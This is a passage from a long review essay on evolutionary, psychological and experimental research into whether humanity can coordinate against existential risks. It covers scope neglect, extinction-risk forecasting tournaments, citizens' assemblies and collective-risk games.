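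Nobody can test this properly, because there is only one known technological civilization. The timing is also a problem. Modern humans began to spread around the world about 200,000 years ago, so if they built a civilization as soon as they were intelligent enough, it's odd that they took so long to start farming. Many scholars think complex societies had to wait for the unusually stable climate of the last 11,000 years or so. If so, people may have been intelligent enough for a very long time before then, and selection could have raised their intelligence well above the minimum needed.

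A half-serious post on the forum LessWrong extends the argument to human hands, which descend from hands suited to climbing trees and may have let humans develop technology at a lower intelligence than other species would have needed. Crows have no hands, and octopuses live underwater, where fire can't burn, so either might have to become much more intelligent than humans before it could build anything dangerous. On this view, the evolution of humans may have been a tragedy, because a clumsier species would have had to become more intelligent first. This only follows if extra intelligence helps a species control dangerous technology more than it helps the species build it.

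The original argument has a similar gap. Even if humans are barely intelligent enough to build a civilization, they may still be intelligent enough to sustain one, and nobody knows how much intelligence that takes. Intelligence may also be the wrong thing to measure, because even very intelligent people in a social dilemma would each gain by defecting.

### Learning from disasters without survivors

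*The Lethal Reality Hypothesis*, a 2026 essay, includes the minimum-intelligence argument but argues that smarter people would fail too, since their competitors would be equally smart. It describes an imaginary monster that will wake in about 200 years and kill everyone unless humanity spends a large but affordable amount on stopping it. Even with excellent and widely accepted evidence of the threat, the essay argues, humanity would almost certainly fail, because leaders, companies and researchers who worked on the problem would lose ground to those who used the same resources for growth, weapons or popularity.

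Competition sometimes rewards preparation. Organisms evolved immune systems because infections are frequent and usually survivable, so those with better defenses left more descendants. But existential threats are rare, and if one strikes, the prepared and the unprepared may die together. People who avert one also gain no advantage over those who didn't help. A commenter on the essay gives the example of a comet heading for Earth. Countries that pay to deflect it save everyone, including rivals that paid nothing and can now outspend them.

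The author also argues that even low risks add up, since a civilization with a 1 percent chance of extinction per century has only a 37 percent chance of lasting ten thousand years. Long-run survival therefore requires the risk to keep falling. This may be less demanding than it sounds, because if the risk started at 1 percent and halved every century, the chance of surviving forever would be about 98 percent.

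Another argument is that shocks that multiply can shrink a civilization even when growth is positive on average. Suppose a civilization's resources either grow by half or shrink by 40 percent each century, with equal probability. The average over many civilizations grows by 5 percent a century. But a single civilization that has one good century and one bad one ends up with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what it had, and it will probably dwindle if this continues. Extreme shocks make this worse. The author admits that this reasoning, taken literally, would doom every organism and species too, and concludes only that survival requires a strong corrective mechanism. That conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether human institutions can be that mechanism, which is what optimists and pessimists disagree about.

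The weakest premise is that people need repeated disasters to learn from. Natural selection needs them, but people can also learn from theory and smaller accidents. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid to practice deflecting a dangerous one, even though no asteroid has ever destroyed a city. This was an easy case because one country could afford it and nobody had to give up a weapon. Commenters on the essay mentioned the international ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. One objected that the essay assumes nearly perfect competition and no foresight, and the author replied that this commenter's more optimistic view could easily be correct.

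### Moral psychology and moral enhancement

In *Moral Hard-Wiring and Moral Enhancement* (2017), the philosophers Persson and Savulescu worry more about people's motives than their intelligence. They think morality evolved because it helped small groups cooperate in competition with other groups, and that this left people with strong concern for family and friends but very little for strangers. People also respond more to one visible sufferer than to a description of millions, care more about the near future than the distant one, and feel less responsible for harm they allow than for harm they cause. These tendencies are much more dangerous now that people have weapons of mass destruction and can alter the climate. Persson and Savulescu doubt that education and better laws will be enough, so they want research into moral bioenhancement, the use of drugs, brain stimulation, genetic modification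 or other biological methods to improve people's moral motivation.

Persson and Savulescu want moral bioenhancement to supplement education and institutions, and they concede that safe and effective methods may never exist. A drug that made people more altruistic might just make them more devoted to their own families, and Persson and Savulescu know of no prospective treatment that would spread concern more evenly. The main argument for research is that the problem is serious enough to justify trying anything promising.

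The philosophers Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan think that hostility to outsiders is a conditional response, and they compare it to the armor that certain water fleas grow only if they detect chemicals from a predator. If disease, scarcity and conflict trigger the hostility, governments can reduce it by making people safer and richer. Persson and Savulescu reply that nepotism thrives in royal courts, where nothing is scarce except power and status, and that people neglect future generations, who threaten nobody. These are good counterexamples to the water-flea model, but they don't show that institutions can't manage these tendencies.

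Powell and Buchanan's stronger objection is that institutions can change behavior without changing motives. A law can make people treat foreigners fairly even if they feel nothing for them, and the threat of punishment affects behavior much more than oxytocin, a hormone that some researchers have considered for moral enhancement. Persson and Savulescu reply that voters must first elect politicians who will pass such laws. They add that governments have failed for decades to adopt workable proposals on climate change and global poverty, and they blame this on people's unwillingness to make sacrifices for others.

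But moral bioenhancement faces the same difficulty, because people with too little concern for others would have to pay for the treatment and agree to take it. A law may be easier to pass, because voters can support a safety agency out of fear for themselves, and the agency can start work without most people coming to care more about others. The failure of past proposals isn't clear evidence that people care little about others. In the ten-state social dilemma, a state could value the others' gains at a fifth of its own and still refuse to contribute, and an observer might wrongly conclude that it placed no value on their gains.

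Other critics dispute the evolutionary history. Segovia-Cuéllar and Del Savio (2021), in *On the use of evolutionary mismatch theories in debating human prosociality*, question whether early humans lived in small, warring bands. The archaeological record lacks evidence of widespread war between groups in the Upper Pleistocene, the last part of the Ice Age, and fighting may have become profitable only after herders and farmers concentrated wealth that others could steal. Some living hunter-gatherers belong to networks about ten times larger than the roughly 150 people that many theories assume. Some experiments have also found no correlation between cooperating with one's own group and being hostile to others. Segovia-Cuéllar and Del Savio don't consider this evidence decisive, and rightly so, since people who left few remains could have fought wars that archaeologists can't detect.

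They also suspect writers of choosing the ancient instincts that suit their politics. Their main example is the economist Friedrich Hayek, who thought a primitive sense of fairness led people to demand redistribution and so endangered the market economy. Persson and Savulescu, by contrast, think evolved attitudes help people accept a world with enormous inequality. Both accounts start from small bands of hunter-gatherers but reach nearly opposite conclusions about what is wrong with modern voters.

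The worry about human motives can hold even if this criticism is right. Psychologists have measured several of these biases in experiments, and if people neglect distant strangers, the origin of that neglect may matter much less than how hard it is to change or work around. Evolutionary history is a poor guide to that difficulty, because some evolved responses are flexible and, as Segovia-Cuéllar and Del Savio note, some cultural habits are very persistent.

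### Competition without rival planets

*Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene* (Waring, Wood and Szathmáry, 2024) argues that the process that let humans cooperate on an enormous scale can't easily produce global cooperation.

In cultural group selection, groups have different customs and institutions, and the differences last because children and newcomers learn the local ones. Groups with more useful customs then grow, conquer their neighbors or attract imitators. Suppose two villages have 100 people each, with 90 cooperators in one and 10 in the other. Over a generation, each defector leaves 1 + p successors, where p is the share of cooperators in the village. Each cooperator leaves 0.1 fewer because helping others takes time and resources.

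| | Cooperators | Defectors | Share who cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative village | 90 → 162 | 10 → 19 | 90% → 89.5% |
| Selfish village | 10 → 10 | 90 → 99 | 10% → 9.2% |
| Both villages | 100 → 172 | 100 → 118 | 50% → 59.3% |

Cooperation can decline within each of two villages but increase overall if the more cooperative village grows much faster. If there were only one village, cooperation would just decline. According to Waring and colleagues, humanity is like the single village. It has one habitable planet and no rival global societies, so competition can't select for societies that manage their planets well. They call this the population structure problem.

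Waring and colleagues add that groups that learn to extract more resources tend to expand, and that they develop rules for managing those resources only later. Whaling ships, for example, came before treaties limiting whaling. The researchers think such rules develop most reliably within a society large enough to cover the whole problem, and note that strong fines for pollution are more common within nations than between them. A global problem would then call for something like a global society, but competition among existing societies favors whichever can extract the most.

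They illustrate the possible futures with a diagram that plots the size of societies against how intensely people cooperate within them. On path A, societies voluntarily cooperate until they can manage global problems. On path B, they compete over scarce resources, which makes each society more united internally and more aggressive toward the rest. More cooperation can therefore make the world more dangerous if it stops at national borders. Waring and colleagues think evolution favors path B, which they say could end in human extinction in the very distant future. The diagram is conceptual, however, and they acknowledge there isn't enough evidence to judge how realistic path B is.

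The argument depends heavily on how important cultural group selection has been. Few researchers deny that larger and better organized societies have often displaced others, as farmers displaced hunter-gatherers. Waring and colleagues also cite gangs of lobster fishers, whose fierce rivalry seems to have made members of each gang cooperate more. It is much less clear that competition between groups explains most human cooperation. Some versions of the theory assume that people copy the majority even when this leaves them worse off. In economic experiments, people more often copy whoever earned the most, which tends to make them less cooperative.

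In the village example, cooperators always do worse than the defectors around them. But real villages can punish defectors, which may make cooperating the better choice even without another village to compete with. People can also redesign rules that work badly. Ostrom described how the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, spent about a decade working out a system for sharing their fishing grounds, without pressure from a rival group. If people can design institutions that work, the lack of rival planets is a smaller obstacle. Competition would not eliminate bad global institutions, but people could still notice that they are bad and change them.

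Selection between groups may also be too slow to matter much here. Conflict between groups probably takes 500 years or more to spread a cultural trait, so it can't explain the international institutions that governments created during the twentieth century. Waring and colleagues estimate that there are only about 200 nations, with a generation time of about 250 years, but some 300 million companies, which last less than 20 years on average. Companies could therefore evolve ways to profit from dangerous activities much faster than governments evolve ways to regulate them. This is plausible, but their only evidence that selection favors pollution is that richer countries emit more carbon per person and corporations with higher revenue emit more in total. Those correlations would exist even without selection, because producing things takes energy.

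Waring and colleagues accept that managing the climate would take far less cooperation than fusing humanity into a single society, and that existing environmental treaties are global institutions of a sort. They also say that models in this field leave out foresight. They conclude that people would have to build global institutions in spite of group selection. Even if this is right, it makes success harder without ruling it out.

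### Anthropocene traps

*Evolution of the polycrisis*, by Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues (2024), compares modern societies to animals in evolutionary traps. Seabirds evolved to eat plankton, and some now die from eating plastic because they can't tell the two apart. An Anthropocene trap, named for the period in which humans have dominated the planet's environment, is a practice that begins as a useful adaptation, spreads around the world and then becomes harmful but hard to abandon. Their main example is antibiotics, which save lives but also breed resistant bacteria. The usual response is to develop new drugs, which breed further resistance.

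Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues identify 14 traps, including short-term thinking, overconsumption, pandemics spread by global travel, and weapons that could destroy civilization. Each trap has four phases: someone adopts an innovation, it spreads worldwide, distance or delay hides its early harms, and some mechanism makes it difficult to reverse. Nuclear weapons are difficult to reverse because people can't easily forget how to build them, even if they dismantle the warheads. The researchers judge that 12 of the traps may have reached the final phase, though four of the 12 might still be in the third.

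The trap most relevant to coordination is "division". People often cooperate within a group because they face a common rival, and humanity as a whole has no rival, so global cooperation may be less stable than national cooperation. This is close to the population structure problem, and Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues cite Waring's paper in support of it, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that outer space, as a hostile environment, might serve as a common rival instead. It seems unlikely to inspire the same loyalty as a human rival, because it poses no threat of invasion.

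Their ratings are mostly expert judgment. Ten of the paper's authors proposed the traps, workshops refined the list, and three authors led the assessment using published data and literature. They also rated the 182 possible effects of one trap on another, and found that nearly half made the other trap worse, while very few made it milder. A different group might have divided the problems differently and obtained other numbers, and Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues describe the exercise as a first step.

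A larger limitation is that the researchers set out to find traps. A list of practices that people have failed to abandon can't show how often people succeed in abandoning harmful ones. To estimate that, researchers would need to list all the harmful practices that once spread worldwide, including those that governments have since phased out, and count how many remain. The existing list is still useful for showing how a society of reasonable people can become committed to something dangerous before anyone sees the harm.

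### Cultural learning and concentrated power

The arguments about intelligence and moral psychology risk treating the limits of individual humans as the limits of human groups. No individual could invent a modern aircraft or the methods for making vaccines from scratch. People can make both because each generation learns what earlier ones discovered and adds to it. Søgaard Jørgensen, Weinberger and Waring (2024), in *Evolution and sustainability*, describe this accumulation of culture as the ecological advantage that made human dominance possible. Waring and colleagues estimate that human groups have grown by eight orders of magnitude over human evolution. Most of that growth happened after farming began, when brains had little time to change, so an individual's ability to cooperate can't set a fixed limit on what a society can do.

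This is probably the best reply to the minimum-intelligence argument. A species may need a certain level of intelligence to start accumulating knowledge, but what it can eventually understand and organize depends on much more than that starting level. The same reply also weakens the claim that people can cooperate only in small groups because their moral psychology is suited to them, since modern states already coordinate millions of strangers.

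But the cultural learning that gave people vaccines also produced dangers such as nuclear weapons. *Evolution and sustainability* summarizes work by Peter Richerson and colleagues, who argue that deliberate human choices, as well as blind cultural selection, drove the growth of environmental damage. People learned and invented on purpose, usually for short-term gain, and Richerson and colleagues want policy to direct the same abilities toward long-term goals. The evidence that groups can learn far more than individuals is very strong, but it doesn't show that groups learn to control a technology as quickly as they learn to build it.

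Luke Kemp, a co-author of *Democratising Risk*, rejects the focus on human nature. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of societal collapse, he argues that people lived in fairly equal groups for most of their past. Large hierarchies, which he calls Goliaths, grew where a few people could seize stored food such as grain, monopolize weapons and prevent others from leaving. Elites competing for status and wealth then made these societies unequal and fragile. Kemp blames today's existential risks on a small number of powerful states, companies and militaries. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and most people have never had a say in whether to build them.

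If Kemp is right, these dangers are poor evidence that humans in general are selfish or short-sighted. His account also suggests reducing the risks by giving ordinary citizens more control over the institutions that create them. However, his historical explanation is hard to test because hierarchy, population growth, farming and war often developed together. Citizens might also choose dangerous weapons if they feared a foreign attack.

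A pessimist could accept much of Kemp's history without changing their mind. If hierarchies appear wherever conditions allow and then conquer more equal societies, concentrated power may be a predictable result of competition between groups. Kemp would still be right that most people didn't choose it, but to show that humanity could have coordinated, he would need to show that most people could have restrained the few who did. This was easier in small bands because members could often walk away from anyone who tried to dominate them.

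## Experiments on how people judge extreme risks, and on ways to improve their judgement

Evolutionary arguments predict that people will neglect harms that are huge, rare or distant. Psychologists and economists have tried to measure how strong this neglect is and whether anything reduces it, which these arguments don't establish.

### Scope neglect and psychic numbing

In 1992 the economist William Desvousges and his colleagues asked American shoppers what they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. Some shoppers read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, others 20,000 or 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. A hundredfold increase in the number of birds saved raised the average answer by a tenth, an effect researchers call scope neglect.

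The survey had weaknesses. As well as giving the three numbers, it described them as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, which don't sound very different. Exxon, which was facing claims over the Exxon Valdez oil spill, paid for the research. The economist Richard Carson later reviewed surveys of this type and found that in most of them people did offer more for larger benefits, though the increase is usually much less than proportional. In a study that Carson ran with Robert Mitchell, a 600-fold increase in the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water raised the average offer only fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. Some of this is reasonable, since a proportional increase would have brought the average offer to over $2,000, and most people have limited budgets. Complete neglect of scope therefore seems unusual, though partial neglect is common.

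The psychologist Paul Slovic has argued that the cause is emotional. He describes what he calls psychic numbing, in which each additional victim adds less to people's concern, and total concern may even fall as the victims multiply. If concern grew with the square root of the number of deaths, for example, eight billion deaths would feel about 89,000 times as bad as one, and the death of everyone would feel only 12 percent worse than the death of four fifths of humanity.

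In an experiment that Slovic ran with David Fetherstonhaugh and others in 1997, people were less willing to support aid that would save 4,500 lives in a Rwandan refugee camp when the camp was larger. In 2007 Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic gave people $5 and invited them to donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, compared with $1.14 for those who read statistics about millions of hungry people.

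Replications of this work have had mixed results. Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the Rokia experiment with about a thousand people and found no evidence that people gave more money to a single identified victim. An earlier meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley (2016) had found a tiny effect, with an average correlation of 0.05. The evidence is stronger for the separate claim that people help less as the number of victims grows. Butts and colleagues (2019) pooled 41 studies and found that this holds on average.

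Yudkowsky gathered many such results in *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008), the classic statement of the pessimistic view. He noted that people judge a danger by how easily they can recall examples, and there are no examples of human extinction to recall. They find a detailed story more probable than a vaguer one that includes it, so they may fear one vivid disaster and overlook the combined probability of all the less vivid ones. They are overconfident, and in a crowd each person waits for somebody else to act. He also suspected that talk of extinction changes how people think, so that even kind people wonder whether humanity deserves to survive.

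Hardly any of the experiments he cited were about extinction, so he was extrapolating from other kinds of judgement. He wrote the chapter partly to help people who study these risks catch their own mistakes, which assumes that the biases can be at least partly corrected. Much of his list has held up. For example, people's estimates drift toward whatever number they have just seen, and when Richard Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated four experiments on this anchoring effect in 36 samples, they found it in all four. Bystander apathy, the bias on his list most relevant to coordination, looks weaker outside the laboratory. Philpot and colleagues (2020) watched security footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, and found that at least one bystander stepped in nine times out of ten. Help was more likely when more people were present.

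### Judgments about extinction itself

In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only extinction would destroy humanity's whole future. He expected most people to disagree.

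Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this on 1,251 people in Britain and repeated it with 855 Americans and 196 Oxford students. They replaced the wars with unspecified catastrophes that kill 80 or 100 percent of people, since participants might doubt that humanity could recover from losing 99 percent. Participants ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and the 80 percent catastrophe, or between the 80 percent catastrophe and extinction. Those who chose the second difference were counted as finding extinction uniquely bad.

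The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions. One replaced people with zebras, and another replaced death with sterility. A third added a reminder that humanity could recover from losing 80 percent of its members and have a long future, but could not recover from extinction. In the utopia version, survivors would eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or sadness.

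| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People committed to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested | not tested |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not tested | not tested |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not tested | not tested |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The percentages are the shares who found extinction uniquely bad. Among the general public, all the differences from the original version are statistically significant except for sterility in the US sample. Excluding people who ranked the outcomes unexpectedly could have distorted the results, since it removed a third of the students who read the original version. But including everyone in the denominator changes little. For example, the British share still rises from 19 percent in the original version to 67 percent in the utopia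 version.

The reminder is probably the most informative manipulation, because it gave people almost no information they couldn't have worked out themselves and still doubled the share in both countries. The utopia version changes the facts, so a reasonable person might well answer it differently. The reminder may partly have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted, but its effect still suggests that many people overlook the long-term future rather than dismiss it. In a blog post of the same title, Schubert (2019) suggests that changes in wording may have especially large effects on this subject because the questions are hard and most people have never thought much about them.

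The majority answer isn't necessarily a mistake. Anyone who counts only the deaths of people alive today should find the first difference greater, because it involves about 6.4 billion deaths and the second 1.6 billion. People also don't need to find extinction uniquely bad to want to prevent it. In a preliminary study of 183 Americans, 78 percent called extinction bad, and on average they rated funding its prevention as more important than funding areas such as education and health care.

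How highly people prioritise preventing extinction depends heavily on how they are asked. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans whether reducing extinction risk should be society's very highest priority, and 63 percent agreed. When they asked another 251 Americans to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transportation and car crashes.

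Ignorance of the danger doesn't seem to explain the ranking. The median estimate of the chance of extinction within a century was 5 percent among the Americans and 15 percent among 143 Chinese participants. Over 90 percent of the Americans thought humanity could do something to reduce the risk. But the median American said the chance of extinction would have to be 30 percent to deserve top priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40 percent.

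Coleman and colleagues then tried two remedies. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, which was meant to make clear how much worse extinction would be. This comparison lowered the median probability of extinction they required before making its prevention the top priority, from 20 to 9.5 percent. Yet when they compared extinction with five ordinary issues, their preferences hardly changed. In the other experiment, with 568 Americans, some took a 10 to 15 minute course on expected value, which means multiplying the probability of an outcome by how good or bad it would be. Most learned the method, but the course didn't change their priorities either. It did lower their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12 to 5 percent, so more of them thought the risk fell below their own threshold.

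Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. Each experiment on its own fits this suggestion, but the difference between their control groups is harder to reconcile with it. On a scale from −3 (favor the ordinary issue) to +3 (favor preventing extinction), the first control group averaged +0.54 and the second −0.68. The researchers recruited both groups from the same website two months apart, so the earlier questions in each survey may have affected answers more than the course did. People can also rank health care first without making any error, if they think extra money would do more good there.

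### Training, selecting and pooling forecasters

The strongest evidence that judgment can improve comes from people who practiced for much longer than a fifteen-minute course. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in which teams of researchers competed to forecast world events. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and won.

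A forecaster who gives an event a probability p receives a Brier score of (1 − p)² if it happens and p² if it doesn't, so lower is better. The project randomly assigned some volunteers to about an hour of training in habits such as starting an estimate from how often similar events have happened. Chang and colleagues (2016) found that the training improved scores by 6 to 11 percent over four years. Working in teams also improved accuracy. Each year the researchers selected the most accurate 2 percent of forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them in teams with each other. Most of them stayed near the top the next year, whereas their accuracy would probably have fallen back toward the average if they had merely been lucky.

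Pooling helps because people's errors partly cancel. Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 60, 70 and 95 percent, and it happens. Their Brier scores average 0.084, but the score of their average forecast, 75 percent, is 0.063. The gain always equals the variance of the forecasts, so averaging identical forecasts doesn't improve the score. The project gave more weight to people with better records, then pushed the average away from 50 percent because each person had only part of the evidence. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the project beat the official control group by 60 percent in its first year and 78 percent in its second.

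These gains were on questions that usually resolved within a year, but nobody can wait to see who was right about extinction before selecting the best forecasters. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy is slow and short-run events that can stand in for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

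The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on the various risks. Participants made forecasts alone, then in teams, and wrote out their reasons. Since the organizers couldn't score predictions about 2100, they paid people for predicting what other participants would say and for giving reasons that others found persuasive.

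The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. For a catastrophe, which the organizers defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 20 and 9 percent. The groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

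*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither the experts nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other side's views. The hope, as the blogger Scott Alexander described it in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead them to converge. Karger and colleagues note that this failure to converge would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence methodically, but less so if they looked for evidence that confirmed their views once there was little risk that events would embarrass them. Strong proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were, both of which support the second explanation.

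The format may also have hindered agreement. Several participants complained afterward about slow written threads and large teams of mostly anonymous strangers, and about half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts also weren't a random sample. About 42 percent of them, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk unusually seriously. The tournament therefore shows that this method failed to produce agreement, but a better method might bring people closer to it.

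A survey of the public that accompanied the tournament gives another reason to be cautious about all such estimates. When the researchers asked for the chance of extinction as odds instead of a percentage, and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median estimate fell from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million. Coleman and colleagues also got an answer of 5 percent from ordinary Americans, but they asked for percentages, so the figure may be weak evidence of what Americans believe. Experts have probably thought more about their estimates, but nobody has shown that their answers don't also depend on how the question is asked.

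By 2025 the organizers could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and that both easily beat educated members of the public. The median of all forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual by roughly one standard deviation. But individuals failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Accuracy also didn't correlate significantly with views about long-term risk, so we can't use the scores to judge whether 1 percent or 6 percent is closer to the truth.

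Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 percent. AI systems did so in July 2025. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent and experts 24.6 percent. The four outcomes were far from independent, because all of them depended on how quickly the same kind of system would improve. If they are treated as one surprise, the evidence favors the experts' view of AI progress by only between 2 and 4 to 1, compared with about 65 to 1 if they were independent. Nor does forecasting fast progress more accurately show that the experts were right about how deadly AI would be.

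### Deliberation among citizens

A society with accurate forecasts still has to decide what to do, and organizers of citizens' assemblies try to improve such decisions. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 had a judge as its chair and 99 other members, chosen to resemble the electorate in age, sex, class and region. The members heard from experts, talked in small groups with trained facilitators and voted in secret. The assembly is best known for recommending more liberal abortion laws, which 66 percent of voters approved in a 2018 referendum.

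Ireland's Citizens' Assembly also spent two weekends in 2017 on climate change, where the costs come early and most of the benefits go to other people. All 13 of its recommendations received at least 80 percent support. Eighty percent of members said they would pay higher taxes on carbon-intensive activities, with some conditions, and 89 percent wanted a tax on greenhouse gases from farming. This suggests that ordinary people can take a slow and diffuse danger seriously. However, there was no control group, and people who give up their weekends for an assembly may be unusually public-spirited. Members could also only advise the government. It later legislated for a rising carbon tax but left out the tax on farm emissions, which would have angered a powerful group of voters.

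Assemblies are slow and expensive, so researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether a language model could do some of the work. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes their system, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part, usually in groups of about five. Each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. The model drafted several statements for the group, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule used those predictions to pick a winner. Members then criticized the winning draft, and the system revised it.

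Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. Agreement within groups also rose afterward by about 8 percentage points, and the revised statements took account of minority criticisms. The benefit seems real but modest, and the mediators were other participants, not professionals. The system had no way to check facts, so a group that shared a misconception could have endorsed a well-written statement of it. Participants also didn't have to keep a promise or give anything up. A statement that both sides of an arms race could sign would be useful, but keeping to it would be harder than agreeing on it.

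### Organizations can correct errors or amplify them

Governments, companies and agencies make most decisions about extreme risks, and the same people can produce very different results depending on how an organization combines their judgments. Suppose each of five officials has a 60 percent chance of taking a genuine warning seriously. If the warning has to pass through all five to reach the minister, it has an 8 percent chance of getting there. If any one of them can take it to the minister, the chance is 99 percent. But if each official also has a 10 percent chance of believing a false warning, the second arrangement lets through 41 percent of false warnings. As with the laboratories in the unilateralist's curse, these figures assume that the officials err independently.

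NASA has handled one extreme risk badly and a much rarer one sensibly. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The engineers were nearly right, since NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, but the managers had authority over launches. The rarer risk was an asteroid impact. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometer wide, and in 2011 it announced that it had. No living person remembers an impact of that size, so the survey shows that availability, the ease with which people recall examples, doesn't always determine what organizations do.

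Yang and Sandberg (2023), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, describe the asteroid researchers as a committed minority, a small group whose persistence gets a risk onto the agenda. They also argue that how a group's members interact matters more than their individual skill. For example, groups do better when members speak roughly equally and know different things, and worse when most people blindly follow each other. But Bates and Gupta (2017) found that members' intelligence explained most of the performance of the groups they tested, so the claim is less settled than Yang and Sandberg suggest. The experiments also give small groups a shared goal, whereas officials from rival ministries or hostile states may process information well and use it against each other.

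Individual voters' errors can affect government policy through elections. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared disaster spending in US counties with presidential election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one, even though a dollar of preparation saved roughly $15 in later damage. Voters presumably gave nobody credit for the asteroid survey either, but the survey, like NASA's later deflection test, was an easy case. It cost only a few million dollars a year in its first decade, so specialists could run it without much public support.

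## Experiments with groups facing a shared loss

Most studies of how people judge extreme risks question them one at a time. Economists and biologists have also put people in small groups, given them real money and told them they could lose it unless enough of them paid to prevent a disaster. Because the researchers choose the payoffs, they can check whether people behave as game theorists predict.

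Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) introduced the best-known design, the collective-risk game, in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. In each group, six students received €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every student put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account. If the account held at least €120 at the end, the students kept whatever they had left. If it held less, they lost all their remaining money with a probability they had known from the start. Nobody got contributions back in either case. An equal share of the target was €20, half of what each student started with. The researchers ran ten groups at each of three probabilities.

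| Chance of losing everything if the group falls short | Average earnings if everyone pays €20 | Average earnings if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Reaching the target increased average earnings only when the risk of loss was 90 percent. At 10 percent, the students would have done better to pay nothing, so their failure to reach the target is weak evidence about their ability to coordinate. They did waste money, though, paying in about €73 per group on average. The failures at 90 percent are more troubling, because a student who expected the other five to pay €20 each would keep €20 by doing the same, but only €4 on average by paying nothing. Half the groups still failed at this assurance game, though only narrowly. Milinski and colleagues point out that it is tempting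 to pay a little less and hope that others will make up the difference.

These results depend on how expensive prevention was. Reaching the target cost half of everyone's money, so it was worthwhile only if the risk was above 50 percent. If it had cost 1 percent of their money, a 2 percent risk would have been enough. The result at 10 percent is therefore not evidence that people would ignore a 10 percent chance of extinction if they could remove it cheaply.

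### Thresholds that nobody can locate

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg tested Barrett's prediction that free riding returns when the location of a threshold is uncertain. They put 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip bought earned each member of the group €0.05, but if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, but the pledges were not binding.

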